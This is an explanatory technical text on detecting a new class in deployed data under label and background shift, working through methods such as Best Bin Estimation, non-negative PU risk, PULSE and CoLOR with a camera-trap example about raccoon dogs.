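The group may still want to know α, to turn d into a probability or to judge whether an inspection is worth the time. The images alone don't determine α. Suppose raccoon dogs make up 2 percent of the deployed images, and someone defines "the new class" as those images plus another 8 percent drawn at random from the known species. The new class's share is then 10 percent instead of 2, but the distribution of deployed images is the same, so no amount of data can show which share is right. Garg and colleagues credit this observation to Blanchard, Lee and Scott, who studied the problem in 2010 under the name semi-supervised novelty detection.

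Blanchard, Lee and Scott ruled out the second description with a condition called irreducibility: the new class must not itself be a mixture of the known-class distribution and something else. To see how this helps, divide the mixture equation by p_known:

p_deployed(x) / p_known(x) = (1 − α) + α p_new(x) / p_known(x)

The last term can't be negative, so the ratio never falls below 1 − α, and it equals 1 − α wherever the new class never appears. Images of roe deer in good daylight are plausibly such a case. If they make up 5 percent of the training images and 4.9 percent of the deployed images, the ratio is 0.98 and α is 0.02. The group doesn't need to know in advance which images are free of raccoon dogs, because they are the ones with the smallest ratio. If no kind of image is entirely free of raccoon dogs, the smallest ratio is above 1 − α and the estimate of α is too low.

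Nobody can list every kind of picture and count it, so practical methods work with the output of a classifier. Lin (2018), in *A Flexible Procedure for Mixture Proportion Estimation in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, reduces each input to a single class probability and then applies a method from the statistics of multiple testing. Garg and colleagues proposed a simpler method in 2021, called Best Bin Estimation. In the terms used here, it takes 1 − d as a measure of familiarity and looks at the images above some threshold c. Let q_deployed(c) and q_train(c) be the fractions of held-out deployed and training images above it. Then

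q_deployed(c) / q_train(c) = (1 − α) + α q_new(c) / q_train(c)

where q_new(c) is the fraction of new-class images above the threshold. If all the raccoon dogs fall below c, the ratio is 1 − α. The method looks for the threshold with the smallest ratio, but a threshold that leaves only a handful of images can give a small ratio by luck. So it first adds a penalty to each ratio:

[(1 + γ) / q_train(c)] × [√(log(4/δ) / 2n_deployed) + √(log(4/δ) / 2n_train)]

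The penalty grows as the number of images above the threshold shrinks. Garg and colleagues set δ to 0.1 and γ to 0.01 in their 2022 experiments. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) uses the method outside new-class detection, to estimate the share of positive examples in unlabelled data.

### Learning from positive and unlabelled data

Statisticians and computer scientists had encountered this kind of data long before anyone applied it to new classes. Garg and colleagues give the example of molecular biology databases that list molecules known to have some property. The molecules missing from the list are not all negative, because nobody has tested most of them. A learner in this setting has some positive examples, many unlabelled ones and no confirmed negatives. Chung, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *Novel Node Category Detection Under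 Subpopulation Shift*, explain how new-class detection fits this setting. The known classes together are the positive class, the training inputs are its labelled examples, and the new class is the negative class, even though it is the one being sought.

Most methods for such data assume that every positive example was equally likely to be labeled. In the forest example, this means that a known animal is equally likely to appear in the training images whatever its species, age or surroundings. In other words, these methods assume no background shift.

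Elkan and Noto's method trains a domain classifier and rescales its output, as above. It estimates the known-class share by dividing the average of 1 − d over the deployed images by the average over the training images. If the domain classifier separates raccoon dogs perfectly, 1 − d is 0 for them and 0.505 for everything else, so the estimate is 0.98 × 0.505 / 0.505 = 0.98. (The appendix by Garg and colleagues prints this fraction upside down, which would make the share larger than one.) The estimate is right only if the new class and the known classes do not overlap. If they do, the method underestimates α.

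Another approach is to train a classifier directly to separate new from known, using a formula for its error that needs no labelled new images. Let A be the average loss over the training images when the right answer is "known". Let B be the average loss over the same images if the right answer were "new", and C the average loss over the deployed images if the right answer were "new". C counts the raccoon dogs correctly, but it also treats 98 percent of the images, the known animals, as if they were new. Subtracting (1 − α)B removes them:

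unbiased risk = (1 − α)A + [C − (1 − α)B]

The bracket equals α times the average loss on the new class. Marthinus du Plessis and colleagues introduced estimators of this kind in 2014.

If a classifier flags 1 percent of the training images and 2.2 percent of the deployed images as new, and each mistake counts as a loss of 1, then A = 0.01, B = 0.99 and C = 0.978. The bracket is 0.978 − 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.0078. Dividing this by α = 0.02 gives 0.39, so the classifier misses 39 percent of the raccoon dogs. The group learns this without identifying any of them. The answer depends heavily on α, since the same rates with α = 0.04 would mean that the classifier misses 69 percent.

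The formula goes wrong when the group uses it to train a flexible network. By memorising which images are deployed, the network can bring C close to zero on the images it trains on, while B stays large. The bracket then becomes negative, although the quantity it estimates cannot be. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, demonstrated this on handwritten digits, with 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits of both kinds. The unbiased risk kept falling on the training data and went below zero. On test data it soon stopped improving and ended higher than the risk of a network trained on 100 even and 50 odd digits with correct labels. They proposed a floor:

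non-negative risk = (1 − α)A + max{0, C − (1 − α)B}

Networks usually train on small batches of images. When the bracket becomes negative in a batch, Kiryo and colleagues' algorithm takes a step that increases it. The network trained this way had the lowest test risk of the three.

The floor is harder to use when the class is rare. For the classifier in the example above, with a batch of 100 deployed and 100 training images, the bracket would be negative by chance alone about a third of the time, so the correction would often respond to noise. Larger batches reduce this problem. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) adapts the non-negative risk to unbalanced classes by changing the loss function.

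Garg and colleagues (2021) deal with memorisation by leaving some deployed images out of training. After each pass through the data, their method uses the current classifier to rank the deployed images by how new they look and keeps only the top fraction α (200 images in the forest example) as provisional examples of the new class. The next pass trains the classifier to separate these from the training images, so training no longer pushes it to memorise the deployed badgers that the method has dropped. Best Bin Estimation supplies α and updates it after each pass. Since the early estimates are poor, training starts with an ordinary domain classifier.

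They tested the combination on CIFAR-10, with five classes as known and five as new, each group making up half of the unlabelled images. With a ResNet, the combination classified 82.7 percent of test images correctly. The non-negative risk reached 77.2 percent and a rescaled domain classifier 76.9, although both used the true α and the domain classifier was also stopped at its best point. The combination's estimate of the share was off by 0.026 on average, compared with 0.192 for Elkan and Noto's. An error of 0.026 is small when the true share is 0.5, but it is larger than the entire share of raccoon dogs.

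### Overfitting and the number of images needed

Ordinary accuracy is a misleading measure of a domain classifier. Without background shift, the best possible classifier labels the 200 raccoon dogs "deployed" and everything else "training", which is correct for 10,200 of the 20,000 images, or 51 percent. A classifier with 51 percent held-out accuracy could therefore be excellent, or it could have learned nothing and scored above 50 percent by chance.

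If the domain classifier is right on 95 percent of the images it trained on but only 51 percent of the held-out ones, it has overfit by memorising the first group. If it is right on 70 percent of the held-out images, raccoon dogs can't explain the result, because they make up only 2 percent of the deployed images. Either the known species have changed or the deployed files differ from the species classifier's training files in some irrelevant way.

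Memorisation also happens late in training. Garg and colleagues trained a linear model with 1,000 features on 250 labelled known points and 250 unlabelled points, half of which were known. Early in training, the model correctly classified the known points among the unlabelled ones. Later it began to fit them as new, and its accuracy on fresh data fell. They suggest stopping the initial training of the domain classifier at the pass where the unbiased risk is lowest on held-out data. Computing this risk doesn't require labels, but it does require a rough value for α.

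The number of deployed images the group needs depends on whether it wants a ranking or an estimate of α. For a ranking, the surplus in some part of the feature space has to be larger than chance would be likely to produce. Suppose the known species divide evenly into 100 kinds of picture, and 60 of the 200 raccoon dogs fall into one of them. That kind would contain about 158 deployed images and 100 training images. With no new class, chance would produce a gap that large only a few times in 100,000. If the group compared only 1,000 images from each set, the counts would be about 16 and 10, and about ten of the 100 kinds would show a gap that large by chance. So 10,000 images can be enough if the raccoon dogs have similar features, but 1,000 probably are not. If the raccoon dogs are spread over many kinds of picture, even 10,000 may be too few. Waiting to collect more images helps only as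 long as the forest stays the same.

Estimating α takes far more images. Suppose Best Bin Estimation finds a threshold above which there are no raccoon dogs, and half of the known images lie above it. With 10,000 held-out images in each set, the ratio there is 0.98 and the penalty is 0.055, for a total of 1.035. A threshold of zero, which includes every image, has a ratio of 1 and a penalty of 0.027. Its total of 1.027 is lower, so the method would pick it and estimate that there are no new images. With 100,000 images in each set, the penalties shrink to about 0.017 and 0.009, and the method would pick the right threshold. If a threshold separated the raccoon dogs from nearly all the known images, 10,000 would be enough, but such a threshold is unlikely to exist for a near relative of the badger.

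An estimate of zero would also stop the 2021 training method, because it would have no provisional new images to learn from. The group could instead keep a fixed number of images after each pass, set at a few hundred.

### When the mix of known species changes

Foxes may have become more common since the group collected its training data. If they make up 10 percent of the training images and 20 percent of the deployed images of known species, a plain domain classifier will give every fox image a d of about 0.66, which the formula turns into a P(new) of 0.5. The 1,960 deployed fox images will then rank above every raccoon dog image with a lower d.

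Garg and colleagues designed a method called PULSE for this case. It assumes label shift, meaning that each known species looks the same in both sets and only the proportions have changed. It also needs strong positivity, meaning that each known species produces some kind of picture that no other species does. It isn't enough that some kinds of picture never come from the new class. Garg and colleagues construct an example with two known classes and five possible inputs in which the same data fit a new-class share of either 0.40 or 0.31.

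PULSE first trains the species classifier on part of the labelled data. It then estimates how common each species is among the deployed images, using Best Bin Estimation on the classifier's probability for that species. If 30 percent of held-out fox images get a fox probability above 0.99, and 6 percent of the deployed images do, foxes make up 6 / 30 = 20 percent of the deployed images. PULSE divides the 20 estimates by their sum so that they describe only the mix of known species. Next, it resamples the training images to match that mix, which in this example doubles the proportion of foxes. Finally, it trains a domain classifier on the resampled data with the 2021 procedure, alternating between estimating α and dropping the deployed images that look most familiar. This produces an estimate of α and a classifier with 21 classes, the 20 known species and "new".

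Subtracting the sum of the 20 estimated shares from 1 would be a simpler way to estimate α, but the estimated shares tend to be too high, and their errors add up. If each were too high by only 0.001, the total error would be 0.02, and the estimated share of raccoon dogs would fall to zero. Garg and colleagues tried this method on CIFAR-100, with 85 known classes and a true new-class share of 0.298. The error was also 0.298, so the estimated new-class share was zero.

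PULSE has a related weakness. If half of the raccoon dogs get the same high badger probabilities as real badgers, the estimated badger share rises from, say, 10 to 11 percent. The resampled training data then contain too many badgers, which hides part of the surplus PULSE is meant to detect.

Garg and colleagues tested PULSE on seven collections of images, text and cell measurements. In each, they chose some classes as new and varied the proportions of the others at random. They compared PULSE with alternatives, including a domain classifier that uses Elkan and Noto's estimate and doesn't account for changes in those proportions. Accuracy here means the percentage of deployed inputs labeled correctly, with "new" as one of the labels.

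| Collection | True α | Error in α, PULSE | Error in α, domain classifier | Accuracy, PULSE | Accuracy, domain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.215 | 0.008 | 0.331 | 86.1 | 47.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.298 | 0.078 | 0.046 | 63.4 | 45.8 |
| Entity30 (photographs) | 0.394 | 0.054 | 0.135 | 58.0 | 43.2 |
| Newsgroups (online posts) | 0.373 | 0.061 | 0.176 | 62.2 | 50.9 |
| Tabula Muris (mouse cells) | 0.637 | 0.058 | 0.071 | 87.8 | 73.0 |
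| BreakHis (breast tumours) | 0.271 | 0.054 | 0.091 | 79.1 | 56.5 |
| DermNet (skin diseases) | 0.313 | 0.043 | 0.083 | 48.9 | 40.6 |

PULSE was more accurate on all seven, and its estimate of α was closer on all but CIFAR-100. It also did better than five earlier methods, most of which flag new inputs with a fixed threshold. The best of these labelled 70.4 percent of the CIFAR-10 images correctly but recognised only 14.5 percent of the new-class images, compared with 88.4 percent for PULSE.

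Both methods did much better with better features. The networks for the Entity30 test had started from random weights. When Garg and colleagues started from a network pretrained without labels on a large collection of photographs, PULSE's accuracy rose from 58.0 to 72.4 percent and its error in α fell from 0.054 to 0.002. The plain domain classifier's error fell from 0.135 to 0.024.

These results are less useful to the conservation group than the table makes them look. The smallest new-class share in the tests was 0.215, more than ten times the raccoon dogs' share of 0.02, and six of the seven errors in the table are at least twice the raccoon dogs' share. Accuracy over all inputs is also a poor measure of the top 100, because with α = 0.02 a classifier that never answers "new" loses only two percentage points.

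PULSE also corrects only for changes in how common each species is. If snow changes how roe deer look on camera, the deployed roe deer form a surplus that resampling by species cannot remove. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (Chaudhari, Wald and Saria, 2025) proves that when the known classes can change in such ways, strong positivity is no longer enough for any algorithm to guarantee better-than-chance results.

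## Ranking when the known classes have changed as well

Suppose roe deer make up 20 percent of the images of known species both in training and in deployment, but have become more active at night. Night pictures of roe deer rise from 4 to 16 percent of the known-species images, and none of these 1,568 pictures shows a new species. A picture of this kind is 0.98 × 4 = 3.92 times as common among the deployed images as among the training images, so a perfect domain classifier gives it d = 3.92 / 4.92 = 0.797. The formula that assumes no background shift then returns

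P(new | x) = 1 − 0.98 / 3.92 = 0.75

The group would expect about 1,176 raccoon dogs among these pictures and find none. PULSE would not help, because roe deer are exactly as common as before.

The ranking can be correct even when the probabilities are wrong. If raccoon dogs look like nothing in the training data, a perfect domain classifier gives them d = 1 and ranks them above the deer. But a trained domain classifier only approximates d, and it can reduce its error more by detecting the deer. On an equal mix of training and deployed inputs, it is right 55.8 percent of the time if it labels only the night deer "deployed", and 51 percent of the time if it labels only the raccoon dogs "deployed". A small model that cannot detect both will learn to detect the deer.

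New classes and background shift often occur together. In their 2023 conference paper *Birds of an Odd Feather*, Wald and Saria give the example of a Michigan hospital that used a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection, but turned it off early in the COVID-19 pandemic because it raised too many false alarms. Patients with COVID-19 were a new group, but the other patients had changed too. At first only people with urgent needs came in, and those with planned operations returned later.

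### Why every method needs an assumption

No method can handle every combination of a new class and a background shift. Wald and Saria prove this with two situations in which the training and deployed images are the same, so a method has to give the same answers in both. Suppose half of the deployed images are of kind C and half of kind D. In one situation, the known species have changed so that they all look like C, and the new species looks like D. In the other, the roles are reversed. If a method is right on 90 percent of the deployed images in one, it is right on 10 percent in the other.

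Chaudhari and colleagues show that strong positivity, the condition PULSE relies on, does not remove the difficulty. Their example has two known classes and four kinds of picture. The table illustrates it with badgers and foxes, and each rare kind has a frequency of 1 percent.

| Kind of picture | Share of training badgers | Share of training foxes | Share of deployed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 0 | 0 |
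| B | 0 | 99% | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1% | 50% |
| D | 1% | 0 | 50% |

Strong positivity holds, because only badgers produce kind A and only foxes produce kind B. But the deployed images contain neither kind, and the data do not determine whether C or D is the new species.

To rule out such cases, Chaudhari and colleagues assume overlap and separability. Overlap means that every kind of known-class input seen in deployment also appears in the training data, though perhaps much less often. Separability, as they state it, means that some classifier can tell the new class from the known classes without error. Read literally, these conditions are too weak, because the example in the table meets both. C and D each occur in training, and a classifier that flags the right one makes no mistakes on the deployed images. Wald and Saria give the version that is needed, in which nothing that looks like the new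 class may occur in the training data. That excludes the example, since C and D both occur there.

Under overlap and this stronger form of separability, the new-class inputs are exactly the deployed inputs of a kind that never occurs in training, and α is their share of all deployed inputs. Unlimited data would therefore solve the problem, but with 10,000 photographs, no two of them identical, a model has to learn which differences indicate a new class.

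Wald and Saria also work with a looser condition, which they call scarcity of unicorns. It requires that whatever is rare in the training data stays fairly rare among the deployed inputs from known classes. To measure this, take every classifier g that flags at most a fraction β of the training inputs, and find the largest value of

2 × |P_train(g flags x) − P_known(g flags x)|

The condition requires this value to be at most some bound ε. In the deer example, a classifier that flags a quarter of the night deer flags 1 percent of the training images and 4 percent of the deployed images of known species. So ε must be at least 2 × (0.04 − 0.01) = 0.06 for β = 0.01, but only 0.006 for β = 0.001.

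### Flagging many deployed inputs and few training inputs

Let F_deployed be the fraction of deployed inputs that a classifier flags as new, and F_train the fraction of training inputs. Let F_known and F_new be the fractions it flags among the deployed inputs from known classes and from the new class. Its error rate on the deployed inputs is

error = (1 − α) F_known + α (1 − F_new)

Since F_deployed = (1 − α) F_known + α F_new, the error can also be written as

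error = α − F_deployed + 2(1 − α) F_known

The share α does not depend on the classifier, and the group can count F_deployed. It can't count F_known without knowing which deployed images show known species. But if F_train is very small and the scarcity condition holds, F_known must be small too. A good classifier therefore flags many deployed inputs and hardly any training inputs. Wald and Saria turn this into a rule:

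maximise F_deployed, subject to F_train ≤ β

They found that networks trained this way gave poor results, because they memorised known-class inputs in the deployed data as new, much as a domain classifier can. The label "not new" is correct for every training image, so they trained with the rule turned round:

minimise F_train, subject to F_deployed ≥ s

Here s is the share of deployed inputs that the classifier has to flag. Chaudhari and colleagues use the same rule. They state it correctly at first, but a later version reverses the inequality, which would allow a classifier that flags nothing.

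Suppose a classifier recognises 160 of the 200 raccoon dogs and wrongly flags 0.2 percent of the images of known species. It then flags 1.8 percent of the deployed images and 0.2 percent of the training images. A classifier that reached 1.8 percent by flagging night deer would have to flag 1.8 / 3.92 = 0.46 percent of the training images. The rule selects the classifier that finds raccoon dogs because it flags fewer training images, even though finding deer better distinguishes the two sets.

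The tolerance β matters when the new class is rare. Both papers set it to 1 percent. With that tolerance, the classifier that flags the most deployed images would flag all 200 raccoon dogs and a quarter of the night deer (392 images), so only a third of the flagged images would show raccoon dogs. Lowering β to 0.1 percent would cut the flagged deer images to 39. But if the group sets aside 2,000 training images to check the tolerance, 0.1 percent is two images, too few for a reliable estimate.

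Wald and Saria prove a bound on the error of the classifier that the first form of the rule selects:

error ≤ best possible error + 4ε + 2(β − β*) + complexity + √(2 ln(1/δ)) × (1/√n_train + 1/√n_deployed)

Here β* is the fraction of training inputs that the best classifier flags, and the complexity term is larger for more flexible models. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − 4δ. At 95 percent confidence, with 10,000 images in each set, the last term alone is 0.059. A classifier that flags nothing has an error of only 0.02, so the group can learn nothing about its raccoon dogs from the bound. Each set would need about 88,000 images for the last term to fall to 0.02.

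### CoLOR step by step

Wald and Saria trained a separate model for each value of s. CoLOR, the method of Chaudhari and colleagues, trains one network for all of them and teaches it to classify the known classes at the same time. For the conservation group, it would work as follows:

1. Set aside part of the training images and part of the deployed images for validation.
2. Build a network that computes one set of features for each image. Attach an output for each of the 20 species and ten novelty heads, which are small classifiers that read the same features. Each head has its own value of s. Chaudhari and colleagues used 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.45.
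3. Train everything together. The species outputs learn from the labelled training images. Each novelty head learns to flag as few training images as possible while flagging at least its share s of the deployed images.
4. On the validation images, discard every head that flags 1 percent or more of the training images. Of the remaining heads, keep the one that flags the most deployed images.
5. Sort the deployed images by the score of that head and inspect the top 100.

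A network can't learn directly from counts of flagged images, because a tiny change in its weights usually leaves the counts unchanged. CoLOR replaces each count with a smooth approximation. In step 3, each head minimises

average loss on the training images + λ × (s − share of deployed images flagged)

where λ sets how heavily a shortfall counts. Training alternates between adjusting the network and adjusting λ. If the head flags too few deployed images, λ rises, and if it flags more than enough, λ falls.

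Many heads fail, so the choice in step 4 is important. Chaudhari and colleagues report the results of all ten heads for five runs on a collection of scene photographs. In one run, seven heads ranked the images no better than chance and three ranked them well. The selection rule picked one of the three without using any labels for the new class.

The share of deployed images that the chosen head flags is a poor estimate of α. In those five runs, the new class made up about 6 percent of the deployed images, and the chosen heads flagged between 8 and 18 percent. When Wald and Saria used the flagged share as an estimate, the average relative errors on their two datasets were 44 and 76 percent. Elkan and Noto's method, which assumes no background shift, was off by 28 percent on one dataset and 660 percent on the other.

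Training the network to classify the known species as well can improve the novelty ranking. When Chaudhari and colleagues removed this task, AUPRC on the scene photographs fell from 0.91 to 0.80. With features from a stronger pretrained network, the task made little difference (0.95 with it and 0.97 without). They suggest that the shared task leads the network to simpler features, but they have not proved this and list it as an open question.

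### A case where the domain classifier fails

Chaudhari and colleagues also prove that a domain classifier can do worse than chance where a constrained classifier does well. They consider one known class and a linear score w·x, where x is the input and w is a list of weights. Training inputs scatter around a point μ, deployed inputs from the known class around −μ, and inputs from the new class around −η, where η is perpendicular to μ. The new class therefore lies in a direction perpendicular to the known class's shift. The inputs have more dimensions than there are examples, so a linear score can fit every example, much as a large neural network can.

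In this setting the domain classifier is the shortest w that satisfies

w·x ≤ −1 for every training input, and w·x ≥ 1 for every deployed input

The constrained classifier is the shortest w that satisfies

w·x ≤ 0 for every training input, and w·x ≥ 1 for every deployed input

When the new class is very rare and η is much shorter than μ, the domain classifier can use μ to separate the training inputs from nearly all the deployed ones. It fits the few new inputs by memorising their random noise, which is easier than using η. On fresh data, the memorised noise doesn't help, and the classifier tends to score known inputs higher than new ones. Chaudhari and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the domain classifier's AUROC is below 0.5 and the constrained classifier's is above 0.9.

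The theorem covers only extremely rare classes. It requires the length of η to be at least 16 / √m, where m is the number of deployed inputs, and its other conditions imply that the length is at most 1 / (16 √(αm)). Both can hold only if α is at most 1 / 65,536, or one raccoon dog in 65,536 photographs. The constrained classifier in the theorem also has to flag every deployed input, whereas each head in CoLOR has to flag a chosen share. The theorem therefore shows that a domain classifier can fail in this way, but the evidence for using CoLOR on a class that makes up 2 percent of the images comes from experiments.

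In a simulation of the same setting with α = 0.15, CoLOR's AUROC fell from 0.94 when the two directions were perpendicular to 0.69 when they were 22.5 degrees apart and 0.29 at 11.25 degrees. CoLOR works only if the new class differs from the training data in a different way than the known classes have changed. If the known species now appear more often at night and raccoon dogs differ from them mainly by appearing at night, CoLOR is likely to confuse the two. The simulation doesn't show whether a domain classifier would do better at small angles, because the printed results contradict each other, with an AUROC of 0.03 and an AUPRC of 0.84 in the same runs.

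### Results on scene photographs

The main experiment uses SUN397, a large collection of photographs of places. The known classes are broad types of indoor scene, such as workplaces or places for shopping and dining. Each class contains several subtypes, such as bakery shops and banquet halls, but the methods are not given the subtype labels. Chaudhari and colleagues created background shift by randomly varying the mix of subtypes between the training and deployed images. For example, bakery shops may be much more common in one set than in the other, though they still belong to the shopping and dining class.

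In each run, the new class was one of three groups of natural outdoor scenes: water, ice and snow; mountains, hills and deserts; or forests, fields and jungles. It made up about 7 percent of the deployed images. Five random mixes for each group gave 15 runs.

The table gives the average AUPRC, which depends more on the top of the ranking than AUROC does. A random ranking would get about 0.07. The methods start from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet in the first two columns of results, and from CLIP, a larger network pretrained on images with captions, in the last.

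| Method | ResNet-50, no shift | ResNet-50, shift | CLIP, shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLOR | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| ANNA | 0.90 | 0.73 | – |
| Domain classifier | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Non-negative risk | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| CAC | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| PULSE | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| ARPL | 0.20 | 0.12 | – |

ANNA is a method for images that, like CoLOR, learns from the deployed inputs. CAC and ARPL train the classifier on the known classes alone, without using the deployed inputs.

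Without background shift, the domain classifier ranked the new class almost perfectly. Outdoor scenes are therefore easy to tell from indoor ones with these features, so the fall from 1.00 to 0.54 comes from the change in the mix of subtypes. CoLOR lost much less and had the best AUPRC in 14 of the 15 runs under shift. It had no advantage without shift, and Wald and Saria found the same for their earlier method.

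Better features closed much of the gap between the domain classifier and CoLOR. With CLIP, the domain classifier's AUPRC under shift rose from 0.54 to 0.87, while CoLOR's rose from 0.91 to 0.95. Switching to a stronger pretrained network is less work for the conservation group than training with constraints, and the group can do both.

It is hard to judge from this experiment how much background shift harms PULSE, because PULSE scored only 0.20 even without the shift. Its last step trains a domain classifier, yet the plain domain classifier reached 1.00. The small size of the new class may explain the gap, since PULSE has to estimate α before it can choose its provisional examples of that class.

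The raccoon dog would be a harder test for all these methods, because it differs from a badger much less than a forest differs from a bakery.

### Weaker results on harder data

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, Chaudhari and colleagues used fish, flowers, birds and aquatic mammals as the known classes and again varied the mix of subtypes. The new class was one of babies, men, butterflies, rockets or streetcars. They trained the networks from random weights. CoLOR reached an average AUPRC of 0.33, compared with 0.24 for the domain classifier and 0.18 for ARPL, and ranked first among the eight methods in 15 of 25 runs. It did best on streetcars, with 0.44. On men it scored 0.20, slightly below ARPL's 0.23.

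Zero-shot scoring with a version of CLIP did far better on the same images, averaging 0.74, but it reached only 0.23 on SUN397, where the scenes are harder to name. These results suggest that broad pretraining can help more than a better way of comparing the two sets when the images are small, simple photographs of common objects.

The third dataset contains Amazon product reviews. The classes are product categories, such as software or musical instruments, with one category held out as new. The background shift is a change in the proportions of positive and negative reviews. CoLOR reached 0.54, the unbiased risk 0.51 and the domain classifier 0.43. These categories are not fully separable. Chaudhari and colleagues trained a classifier with the correct labels for the new category, and it fell short of the performance they had set as a test of separability. CoLOR still had the best AUPRC in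 21 of 30 runs, so it can tolerate some violation of the separability assumption, though its lead over the unbiased risk was small.

A random ranking has an AUPRC of about α, so comparing these figures requires knowing α. Chaudhari and colleagues report α as 0.16 for CIFAR-100 and 0.07 for the reviews in their overview of the experiments, but swap the two values in their summary of results. Their detailed results for each class agree with the summary. With the summary's values, CoLOR's 0.33 on CIFAR-100 is almost five times the random level of 0.07, and its 0.54 on the reviews is a little over three times the random level of 0.16.

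Wald and Saria had tested the constrained rule on two other kinds of data. In MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records, the new class was patients with one type of condition. In Tabula Muris, the collection of mouse cells, it was one cell type. They varied the proportions of the other groups at random. Averaged over the raw results they print for each run, the AUPRC on the patients was 0.40 for the constrained rule and 0.32 for the domain classifier. On the cells, it was 0.68 and 0.58.

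The gains are consistent across photographs, text, patients and cells. But Wald and Saria also co-wrote the CoLOR paper, so all of this evidence comes from one group of researchers, who chose the shifts and set up the competing methods.

### How rare the new class can be

On SUN397, Chaudhari and colleagues found CoLOR's advantage clearest when the new class was small (α below 0.2), and the other methods quickly caught up once α exceeded 0.3. A large new class accounts for much of the difference between the two sets, so a domain classifier learns to recognise it despite the background shift.

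The mouse-cell runs show the same pattern. In the run with the largest new class, 24 percent of the deployed cells, both the constrained rule and the domain classifier had an AUPRC above 0.99. In a run with a new class of 1.8 percent, close to the raccoon dogs' share, the constrained rule reached 0.51 and the domain classifier 0.27. But results at this size vary a lot. In a run with a new class of 1.1 percent, the constrained rule reached 0.76 and the domain classifier 0.66.

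The new class can also be too rare for these methods to work. Wald and Saria report that every method did poorly when the new class was below 0.2 percent, and they left such classes out of their experiments. Chaudhari and colleagues saw all the competing methods fail below 1 percent. The raccoon dogs, at 2 percent, are near the lower end of the range where anyone has shown that the constrained rule works.

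The candidate values of s should include some near the suspected size of the class. When Chaudhari and colleagues restricted the candidates to values between 0.2 and 0.45, the AUPRC for water, ice and snow fell from 0.93 to 0.59, because the true share was only about 0.06. A head that has to flag at least 20 percent of the deployed images must also flag many known ones, so it learns to separate new images from known ones less well. For a class of about 2 percent, the group should add candidates such as 0.01 and 0.03.

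### When the assumptions fail in the forest

Overlap fails completely if every deployed image differs from every training image in some irrelevant way. Suppose the new cameras print the date in a corner and the old ones did not. A novelty head can then meet its constraint perfectly by flagging all the deployed images and none of the training images, but its ranking is useless. If the chosen head flags most of the deployed images, there may be such a difference.

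Separability fails if some raccoon dogs look just like badgers in the training data. The constraint keeps those raccoon dogs out of the flagged set, because flagging them would mean flagging the training badgers too. The method can still find the other raccoon dogs, such as those whose faces are clearly visible.

Wald and Saria suggest measuring background shift with a second dataset that contains no new class. For the conservation group, this could be last season's images, if it is confident that no new species was present then. The group would train a classifier to flag as many of those images as possible while flagging at most 1 percent of the training images. If the classifier flags 5 percent of last season's images, background shift alone can produce that share, so a flagged share of 5 percent this season would not be evidence of a new species. The check assumes that, apart from any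 new species, this season differs from the training data no more than last season did.

The overlap assumption also fails when a known species appears in a form that no training image shows. Suppose mange spreads through the fox population after the group collected its training data, and 300 of the deployed images show hairless foxes. Like the raccoon dogs, these foxes are common in the deployed images and absent from training. A perfect constrained classifier flags both, so the flagged share is 5 percent instead of 2, and three in five flagged images show foxes. More data would not help tell the two groups apart, because the training distribution includes neither.

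## Testing a ranking before relying on it

The conservation group can now rank its 10,000 images in several ways, and the top 100 to look at will differ from one ranking to another. It doesn't know yet that the images include raccoon dogs, so it can't use them to compare the rankings. But it has labelled images of 20 species, and it can compare the rankings by pretending that one of those species is new.

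### Withholding a known species

To run the test with badgers, the group would:

1. Find deployed images that people have already labelled, such as last season's.
2. Remove all badgers from the training images, including any in the background of a picture labelled as another species, and retrain the classifier on the other 19 species.
3. Assemble a mock season of 10,000 of the labelled deployed images: 200 badgers, and 9,800 images of the other species in their usual proportions.
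4. Rank the mock season with each method and count the badgers in the top 100. A domain classifier or CoLOR has to train again on the mock season, without its labels.
5. Repeat with other random draws, and then with other species.

Deleting the badger output from the existing classifier is not enough, because the network would keep the features it learned for recognising badgers. The 200 badger images should also come from the deployed images. Those from the old training set would have the old cameras' picture quality, and a domain classifier would rank them as familiar for that reason alone.

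The 9,800 other images matter just as much, because they can displace badgers from the top 100. They should include the fog, mange and night pictures. The same applies to tests in medicine. According to *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026), public archives of skin images mostly show lighter skin and cancer-related conditions, while many patients have darker skin and conditions such as eczema or scabies. A test that added eczema to otherwise familiar pictures would leave out the change in skin tone.

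This season's unlabelled images are unsuitable as the background because they contain the raccoon dogs, even though they also contain the shift the group is worried about. The test would count every raccoon dog in the top 100 as a mistake, and so penalise the methods that find them. A group without a labelled season can set aside all the training images from a few cameras and treat those as deployed.

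A single draw is noisy. If a method puts 40 badgers in the top 100, chance alone could easily change that count by five in either direction, and bursts of near-identical photographs increase the noise.

### Which species to withhold

*Mixture Outlier Exposure* (Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues, 2021) tested seven detection methods on collections of aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds. It split each collection at random three times, into 90 to 200 known classes and 12 to 55 withheld ones. At a threshold that accepted 95 percent of the images from known classes, most methods detected at least about 80 percent of the images from other collections, such as cars shown to a bird classifier. But on three of the four collections, every method detected less than 30 percent of the images from withheld classes.

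A group that tests only on easy species will overestimate how well the ranking works. Wild boar look like nothing else on the list and should be easy to find. Roe deer are harder, because the classifier still has a class for red deer. How closely two species are related is only a rough guide to difficulty. The raccoon dog belongs to the dog family, like the fox, but looks more like a badger. A group can identify a hard case by checking whether the retrained classifier gives nearly all the withheld animals the same label with high confidence.

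The group should withhold some rare species too, because removing a common species takes away much of the training data and noticeably changes the classifier, whereas removing a rare one changes little. Rare species that stay in the training data can also cause problems. Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026) note in *MARVEL* that classifiers trained on unbalanced data often mistake rare known classes for new ones. A species with 30 training images may therefore fill many of the top places in the ranking, so the group should record which known species appear there.

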